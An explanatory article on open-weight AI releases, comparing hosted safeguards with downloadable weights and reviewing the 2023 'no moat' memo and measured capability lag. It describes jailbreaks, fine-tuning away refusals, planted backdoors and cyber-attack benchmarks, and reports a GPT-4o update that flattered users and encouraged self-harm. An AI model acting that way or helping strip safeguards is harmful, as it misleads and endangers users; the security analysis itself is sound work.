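# Open-weight AI releases: why companies publish their models and whether this raises or lowers security risk

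## What open weights are and what changes once they are published

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether publishing the weights of strong models raises or lowers security risk. Much of that disagreement arises because publication changes who controls the model.

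### What a copy of the weights allows

To produce text with a language model, software cuts the user's request into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The last layer gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The software picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers by which the model multiplies at each layer. To set them, the developer repeatedly runs the model over vast amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer then stores the finished weights as a set of files. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

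Anyone who has those files needs only hardware and free software to use the model. OpenAI directs users of its gpt-oss open-weight models to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and to several free programs that run them. Hardware is the bigger obstacle. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory, so running a private copy requires owned or rented data-centre machines. Smaller models need less hardware. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top score on a general ability index, and the best that runs on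 a single graphics chip scores 23 points below it.

Someone who can meet those costs has options that a customer of a hosted service lacks, such as keeping requests and answers on their own machines. When Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model in December, it cited customers who wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data.

People usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes as uses. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without permission. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but only through their own service, and they can refuse a job.

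Anyone who has the weights can also share the model, with or without changes, so harmful versions spread alongside useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Finally, the holder can keep the model for good. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, cites this as a benefit in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), describing open weights as a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A business that builds on a hosted model has no such assurance.

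### From hosted access to open source

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges developers' options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. One of these, staged release, is a progression through the others, in which the developer widens access step by step and watches for trouble. The table below follows a later version by Bengio and colleagues. Its last example, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, comes from *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build OLMo.

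| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also order an adapted version | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
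| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study the training, within limits on use | BLOOM |
| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | OLMo |

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, disagrees. In its *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, open weights means only that the trained parameters are accessible, while open source also requires code, data and suitable licensing, so that anyone can use, study, modify and share the system. A July 2025 Linux Foundation publication compared a weights-only release to compiled software, which a machine can run but a person cannot easily read. The comparison fits studying a model, since nobody can tell from the weights what went into the training. It fits modifying one less well, because changing a compiled program without its source code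 is laborious, whereas fine-tuning works directly on the weights and needs none of the original data.

Few prominent releases are fully open. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no motive to understate how open the field is. Fully open models exist outside that group. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code.

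Licences vary too. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss among those with permissive licences, which let people use, modify and sell the models freely. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI above a threshold of $20 million. Other licences forbid certain uses. Many of these terms have yet to come before a court. A licence's ban on misuse is also unlikely to deter someone who already plans to commit a crime.

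Of the steps in the table, the one from API access to downloadable weights matters most for security. Publishing data and code helps researchers, but the developer loses control of the model as soon as the weights are published.

### One request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose a person wants a program that will break into a company's web server, and asks a hosted model to write it. The developer has a chance to intervene at each of these points:

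1. The person signs up. The developer can refuse an account, or reserve some abilities for people it has checked. Anthropic's *Safeguards* support pages, from the company that makes Claude, cover both identity verification and a Cyber Verification Program.
2. The request reaches the developer's servers. The developer can log it and limit how many more the account may send. If the person comes through another company's product, Anthropic invites that company to attach a scrambled user ID, with which Anthropic can trace a violation more precisely. The company may decline.
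3. A filter checks the request. Anthropic uses what it calls classifiers, versions of Claude that it has instructed or fine-tuned to detect particular violations in real time. It can run several at once, and a developer can block whatever they flag.
4. The model responds. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so the model may refuse even if the filter missed the problem.
5. A second filter can check the answer and stop it from reaching the person.
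6. Software and staff review what happened. The developer can warn, suspend or ban the account. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. About 36,000 users appealed, and Anthropic reversed some 1,500 of the bans.

The system doesn't stop all misuse. Casper and colleagues note that carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, can draw harmful answers from closed models as well as open ones. Anthropic's ban figures are old, cover every kind of violation and don't measure how much misuse went unnoticed. Still, a person who gets past one check faces the others, and faces them all again with the next request.

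Now suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and asks it for the same program. They may not need to sign up. Some developers restrict who can download, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because anyone with approval can send the files to someone without it. The request never leaves the person's machine, so the developer cannot log or review the exchange and has no account to limit or ban. The developer may have published filters to go with the model, as OpenAI did with a pair of safety models called gpt-oss-safeguard, but the person can leave them off.

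The fourth point still applies after publication, because the training that makes a model refuse is part of the weights. So is the effect of anything the developer did to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot AI, for example, says it cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to weaken the refusals or teach it what it lacks, and can try as often as their hardware allows without anyone noticing. The developer has to build all of its protections into the files before publishing them.

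Many users of open-weight models fall between these two cases, because they rent the model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. AISI did this for its own tests, using hosts other than the models' developers. A host can log and filter traffic and ban users, as the developer of a closed model can. But the host decides whether to do so, and a customer who dislikes its rules can move to another host or download the model.

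The lack of a hosted product's safeguards also affects businesses that use open-weight models for legitimate purposes. In its August 2025 documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI warned that some adopters would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

### The security risks at issue

The first risk in the debate over open weights is misuse in cyberattacks. An attacker might ask a model to find vulnerabilities (software flaws that can be used to break security), to write exploits (working methods or programs that use those flaws), or to carry out an entire intrusion. AISI tests for both narrow skills and whole attacks. Taking over "The Last Ones", one of its simulated company networks, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws,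 so it is hard to say in advance who gains more from a model that has them.

Biological misuse means using a model to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen, especially by people who could not do so alone. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that keeps its model closed can respond to such a result by tightening its filters and monitoring, but one that plans to publish the weights has to make the model itself safe enough or withhold it.

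The remaining risk falls on the people and companies who run the model. Several parties may fine-tune or repackage an open-weight model between its first developer and its final user. Casper and colleagues point out that any of them could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Harm can also be unintentional. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, such as weakness to manipulated inputs, and that its developer cannot make them install a corrected version.

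### Why a release cannot be recalled

Two OpenAI releases from 2025, compared by Casper and colleagues, illustrate the difference. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

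Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers. But this does little to stop a determined person, who can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Leaked weights can't be recalled either. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

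This permanence makes publishing weights a harder decision than opening a hosted service, where the developer can start cautiously, watch what people do and correct its mistakes. Before publishing weights, a developer has to judge what people will be able to do with the model after years of fine-tuning, with methods and tools that may not exist yet.

### Releases from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI tried to reduce that problem with GPT-2, the first prominent case of staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's account of the process, explains that OpenAI feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or mass-produce abusive posts. It therefore published the smallest version first and studied the effects before releasing each larger one. The delay offered limited protection, since by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken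 with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2 themselves. When OpenAI published the full model that November, it reported that a partner institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but said it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

GPT-2's staged release took nine months. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap between hosted access and public weights was 12 days. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Most of the dates below come from Lambert's timeline.

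- February to November 2019: OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion.
- July 2022: BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, published BLOOM with its data and code.
- February 2023: Meta offered LLaMA to researchers, and the weights soon leaked.
- July 2023: Meta published its successor, Llama 2.
- September 2023: the French company Mistral AI published Mistral 7B.
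- July 2024: Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights.
- January 2025: DeepSeek published R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests.
- August 2025: OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2.
- June 2026: the Chinese company Zhipu published GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when AISI ran its tests.
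- July 2026: Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights, as Willison (2026) noted, took the size record from a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion.
- August 2026: Zhipu published GLM-5.3.
- November 2026: Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

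## The leaked Google memo and how its predictions fared

The best-known prediction about open-weight models dates from April 2023, a month after Meta's LLaMA leaked. A Google engineer argued in an internal memo that outside developers who built on freely available models would overtake both Google and OpenAI. *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), published by Bloomberg, reported that the author was Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, and that colleagues had shared the memo thousands of times. Sernau did not respond to Bloomberg, and Google did not comment on the memo's contents.

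Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, after an anonymous member of a public Discord server shared it. They confirmed that it came from Google but stressed that it was one employee's opinion. They disagreed with it, as did other researchers they asked. A "moat" is a lasting advantage that protects a company from its competitors. Fortune (2023) traced the metaphor to the investor Warren Buffett.

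Google was becoming less open about its research at the time. The Decoder's *Someone at Google thinks open-source AI is winning the race*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the company's AI chief Jeff Dean had told researchers in February that they could share work publicly only once it was part of a product. The Decoder suggested that the memo might be a reply to that decision.

### The argument

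Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. By 3 March someone had leaked them. The leaked model could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Sernau thought the licence would hardly restrain individuals, since prosecuting them was impractical.

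Outsiders improved the model quickly and for very little money. On 12 March a developer got it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, hand-sized computer. A day later Stanford University released Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and another developer showed how to do that training within hours on a single consumer graphics card. On 18 March Georgi Gerganov made LLaMA fast enough to be practical on a MacBook by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the more usual 16, which shrinks a model with 13 billion weights from 26 gigabytes to 6.5. The next day a group from several universities released Vicuna, which had cost $300 to train on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

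*Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes a chart Sernau used to illustrate the pace of improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4 had graded several models' answers, with ChatGPT's score set at 100%. LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76% and Vicuna 92%, one point below Google's chatbot, Bard. Vicuna appeared three weeks after LLaMA. Sernau called the grading method "suspect" but believed the improvement was real.

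He also expected the improvements to accumulate. One contributor could teach a model to follow instructions, another could add dialogue, and a third could add tool use. A company that trained a giant new model from scratch would discard these improvements each time. Sernau concluded that small models that many people worked on would eventually beat large ones. Image generation seemed to offer a precedent, because the release of Stable Diffusion had led to marketplaces, interfaces and product integrations that never developed around OpenAI's DALL-E.

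The memo's most quoted comparison is that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. This understated what the outsiders' models cost to make. Sernau did not itemise either sum, but his timeline gives $100 as the cost of fine-tuning models such as Berkeley's Koala, which were built on LLaMA weights that Meta had already paid to train.

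Sernau therefore concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model once free, unrestricted ones were comparable in quality. Secrecy would not help, because researchers kept leaving Google and taking what they knew to its rivals. Rules on how people used the models would not help either, since anyone with a forbidden purpose could choose a free, unrestricted one.

He advised Google to learn from outside developers and work with them, make it easier to connect other companies' products, and take models with fewer than 20 billion weights more seriously. He also said it should publish the weights of small versions of its language models and accept some loss of control. He thought Android and Chrome had shown what Google could gain from owning a platform on which others built, and that Meta was already gaining in this way because developers everywhere were improving its architecture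 for free. In his view, OpenAI was making the same mistake as Google, and open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse them" unless it changed course.

### How LoRA makes fine-tuning cheap

Much of this argument depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021). Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. The training software must store extra numbers for each weight to calculate its next adjustment, so training needs far more memory than running the model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

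The weights in each layer of a model form grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. Full fine-tuning replaces the original matrix, W, with W + ΔW, where the change, ΔW, has as many entries as W. LoRA uses a small number r, called the rank, and builds ΔW by multiplying a matrix B, with 4,096 rows and r columns, by a matrix A, with r rows and 4,096 columns.

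At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. Multiplying every number in the column by every number in the row produces the full grid of changes, so 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 update is the sum of eight such grids. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which uses rank 8, gives the count of trained numbers as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. Here that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 numbers in the original matrix.

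This saving limits ΔW to simple patterns. Hu and colleagues guessed that such patterns are enough to adapt a trained model to a new task, and their experiments supported the guess. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on four families of models, and a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. B contains only zeros when training starts, so the model begins unchanged. After training, the developer can add the product BA to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

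For GPT-3, LoRA reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file that stores an adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, small enough to share easily. Sernau also saw a legal advantage, since developers could share their updates without sharing Meta's files.

He was also right that updates can add up to a larger change. The sum of two rank-8 updates can have rank 16, and 512 of them could in principle produce a change of full rank in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. But rank measures how varied a change can be, not whether it improves the model. Updates that different people trained separately may interfere with one another. Each update also fits only the exact weights it was trained on. In Latent Space's *No Moat*, a podcast recorded on the day of the leak, Simon Willison explained that retraining the base model makes its old LoRAs useless. He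 thought this supported the memo, because a five-year-old open model with layers of LoRAs from all over the world might outperform a company's newest one.

### Objections in 2023

Some of the first critics accepted Sernau's account of the technology but not his conclusions about business. In *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert replied that turning a raw model into a good assistant took data that outsiders did not have. His rule of thumb was that a developer needed at least 10,000 written answers, and then 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Outsiders were relying on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and he considered at best about half of those usable. He guessed that OpenAI and Google might each receive 100,000 new prompts a day.

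Lambert also doubted that people would switch to open models. He thought most users abandon a habit only for something about ten times better, and ChatGPT and Bard were already free. He also noted that the new open models were mostly trained on the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which weakened the memo's claim that Google needed outside developers more than they needed Google.

Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI and championed open models, still believed that closed models would always outperform them. According to the Latent Space podcast, his reason was that a closed developer can build on whatever others publish, while outsiders cannot build on a closed model. Alessio Fanelli, one of the podcast's hosts, argued that even if the best model were free, few organisations could afford the hardware to serve it to large numbers of people.

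Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told The Verge's Nilay Patel that July that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail (Patel, 2023, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*). He expected Google to produce the next breakthroughs because it had produced so many of the earlier ones, saying "I would bet on us." This expressed confidence more than it answered Sernau's reasoning. On safety, he said that people who lacked the skill to build a powerful system could still reconfigure a published one for malicious purposes. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak for this to matter much, but expected that to change.

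The most careful test was *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). All seven researchers behind Koala, which Sernau had cited, also worked on this study. The memo had reported that users rated Koala as good as ChatGPT or better more than half the time. *The False Promise* tested whether such ratings meant that the models had ChatGPT's abilities.

The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on varying amounts of ChatGPT output. About 70 paid raters then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged around 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good or better. The imitations did less well on tests with right and wrong answers. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31.

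The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. As the training data grew, LLaMA went from using lists in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did to 81%, and the share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters who lacked expertise or time mistook the confident tone for accuracy. GPT-4 showed the same pattern as a judge, which casts doubt on the scores in Sernau's chart.

Imitation did work on a narrow target. When the team trained the same LLaMA only on factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated, its score rose to 27. But matching ChatGPT broadly would have required either an enormous and varied collection of its answers or a stronger starting model, and Gudibande and colleagues recommended the stronger model. They expected companies with superior data, computing power or methods to keep their advantage. Their experiments used simple training methods on models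 with at most 13 billion weights, and they acknowledged that more advanced methods might copy more.

### The predictions in late 2026

| Sernau's prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open models would quickly close the quality gap | Largely right |
| Open models would eclipse the closed labs | Wrong so far, though some passed Google for a time |
| Small models would beat giant ones | Wrong among the most capable models |
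| Shared fine-tunes would accumulate and make retraining a handicap | Wrong |
| Companies could not keep their methods secret | Largely right |
| Restrictions on closed models would be pointless | Partly right |
| Customers would not pay for restricted models | Wrong so far |

SemiAnalysis returned to the subject in August 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the years since 2022 into three eras. The first focused on training larger models, the second on models that reason through a problem before answering, and the third on agents that carry out tasks. In each era, a closed lab jumped ahead, then other developers worked out what it had done and copied it, with some help from distillation (training on the stronger model's outputs). The team tested models from each era on benchmarks that mattered at the time, and found that open models matched the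 first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

That is good evidence that open models catch up quickly, but weaker evidence of a steady trend, because it covers only three eras and the team chose the benchmarks partly by taste. Matching an era's first closed model is also easier than matching the best closed model available by then. In early December 2026, Raschka still put the leading open-weight model about three months behind the leading public closed ones.

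Sernau also thought the gap had nearly closed already, describing the best open models of spring 2023 as "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". But Cloutier and colleagues identify Llama 2, which Meta published that July, as the first open model to approach the frontier. Even Willison, who admired the memo, said on the day of the leak that none of the open models quite matched GPT-3.5.

Google itself came closest to being overtaken by open models, while the leading closed labs stayed ahead of them. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported in August that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an independent index. Some of the Chinese models that had outperformed it were open. But Google had led the field with Gemini 3 in late 2025, and the engineers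 who spoke to Nolan blamed its decline on the company's neglect of coding. The ranking also predates Gemini 4, which Google said it was already training.

Sernau's preference for small models has not held up among the most capable models. Kimi K3 has about 215 times as many weights as Vicuna and five times as many as the 540-billion-weight model in his comparison. Small models have improved a great deal, and Lambert noted in 2023 that Google's PaLM 2 was reportedly smaller than its predecessor and much better. But in Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one graphics chip is far behind the leader.

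Developers also kept moving to new base models and leaving their old LoRAs behind, rather than adding shared fine-tunes to LLaMA until nobody needed a new base. A LoRA update changes the values of a model's weights, not their number, so no series of updates to LLaMA could have produced Kimi K3, which has a different number of weights. Improvements still build on earlier weights, as when Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a single company did that work.

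Sernau's view of secrecy has held up better. Cloutier and colleagues believe that nothing stays secret forever and that only the delay varies. Researchers also continue to leave Google for its rivals. Nolan reports that in one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic.

He was only partly right to dismiss usage restrictions. Anyone who wants a model without rules can download one, and the models available are far stronger than in 2023. But while open models trail closed ones, a closed developer's controls still apply to whatever only its newest model can do. Those controls limit access to such capabilities until open models catch up, which happens sooner when the lag is shorter.

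### Who did the catching up

Sernau imagined many contributors, writing that the barrier to entry had fallen to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". That fairly described the people adapting LLaMA in spring 2023, since his timeline consists mostly of university groups, small companies and individual programmers. It never applied to training LLaMA itself, which Meta did with the resources of one of the world's largest technology companies.

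Companies also developed the models that later came within months of the frontier, and Moonshot AI and Zhipu released the leading ones of 2026. This is hardly surprising given how much such models cost to develop, and Gudibande and colleagues' results had roughly implied it. They found that a better base model improved performance far more than additional imitation data did, and a better base model was what volunteers could least afford.

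Volunteers have mattered more in making models usable. Gerganov's project popularised shrinking weights to 4 bits, and LoRA lets people with modest hardware specialise a model they could never have trained. These contributions have spread models' abilities to more people and machines but have not made the most capable models better.

Sernau argued in the memo that no company could stop the spread of open models. He was right about models that are already public, but new ones at the level of Kimi K3 depend on the few companies that can afford to train them, and those companies can keep their next models closed.

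### What customers have paid for

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, is a useful test of the prediction about customers because it disclosed its finances in 2026 while preparing to go public. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). That was 45% more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*) and about twelve times the figure for a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*).

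Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to a regulatory filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The run rate had risen by $10 billion in October, and 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

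Sernau's prediction applied only if the free alternatives were comparable in quality. For most of the period they were not, so Anthropic's earlier sales are little evidence either way. The second half of 2026 is a better test. Cloutier and colleagues judged that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, published in July and August, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had pushed Anthropic's run rate past $65 billion. Anthropic's sales kept growing that autumn, when they should have suffered if customers left as soon as a free model could do the job.

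A few months is a short test, however, because large customers take time to change suppliers. The filing itself includes a warning that growth could slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

Part of the explanation may be that someone still has to pay for the hardware to run free weights, much as Fanelli had objected in 2023. Many customers do choose open models despite this expense. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March, although the comparison is rough because the figures are five months apart.

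Businesses may also be starting to use open and closed models for different work. Lambert, writing in Interconnects in 2026, expects businesses to use open models mainly for automated and low-cost tasks. He sees closed coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the best current route to very large revenue. On that view, closed models' lead of a few months matters a lot to customers whose hardest tasks need the newest model, but hardly at all to those sorting invoices.

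A moat protects profits, so high sales alone do not prove that Anthropic has one. Dina reports that the company made a third-quarter profit on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs. 24/7 Wall St. reports an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and EconoTimes reports that about half is due by the end of 2030. The company will owe this money even if open models force prices down. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' worry about this and think it somewhat exaggerated. Many more customers have so far paid for restricted models than Sernau expected, but it is still unclear whether sellers can keep prices high enough to cover their costs.

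## How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models' lead of a few months matters for security as well as sales, because it gives defenders what AISI describes as preparation time. Estimates of this lead made in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers tested and which dates they measured between.

### How researchers measure lag

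Researchers measure lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model on some test, then counting the days between the two releases. Raschka did this with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is less suitable for comparing models over several years because its tests change from one version to the next.

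Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index. The first public closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at the start of September 2026. Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. It keeps growing until someone publishes a better open model, because until then anyone who relies on open weights is still working with what Anthropic's customers had in September.

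The lag grows by one day every day and drops when a stronger open model appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it in July. If no better open model had followed, it would have been more than 190 days behind by early November. Measuring the lag only at release therefore understates the average over a year.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
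| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

These five releases show no steady trend. Ergo's figure is high partly because it was the best American open model but not the best overall. It scored 323, below the Kimi model released four weeks earlier. Raschka puts the leading American open-weight model about three months behind the leading Chinese one.

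The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before publishing the weights, and counting from that day would give a lag of 52 days. The later date is the relevant one for security, because until then Moonshot could still monitor and refuse requests.

### General ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better.

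This result depends heavily on the word "significantly". Each model's score is an estimate, so Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch used a generous rule, counting an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat an earlier closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

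Mozilla estimated a similar lag, 4.4 months, from data on how long a task models can complete. METR, an independent evaluator, produces the data by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, that length has doubled every 5.5 months, which means it grows by a factor of about 1.74 (2^(4.4/5.5)) in 4.4 months. So when closed models can complete 12-hour tasks, open ones can complete tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla found that the open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year, but extrapolating this way is risky because developers who learn partly by copying a leader will find it harder to pass one.

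The gap also varies by task. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking of website-building ability based on developers' blind votes. It was half a point behind OpenAI's Sol on a test of command-line work. On professional tasks graded by experts, however, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. The models' developers ran most of these tests themselves.

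### Cyber ability

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 needed only a technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 required an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, so high scores on easy tasks were not hiding weak results on expert ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

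The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. Each model made ten runs on "The Last Ones", a 32-step range, using up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when it was new.

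From its combined results for GLM-5.2, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. Its earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, had put the lag at six to ten months. AISI treats the result from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. The number of steps a model completes also does not show whether it stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders, so none of these results directly predicts success against a well-protected company.

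Open models were also much cheaper to run, as these figures from AISI show. The figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI rented the open models from other hosts.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
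| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help when the model succeeds occasionally and the attacker can keep trying, but much less when the model always gets stuck at the same point.

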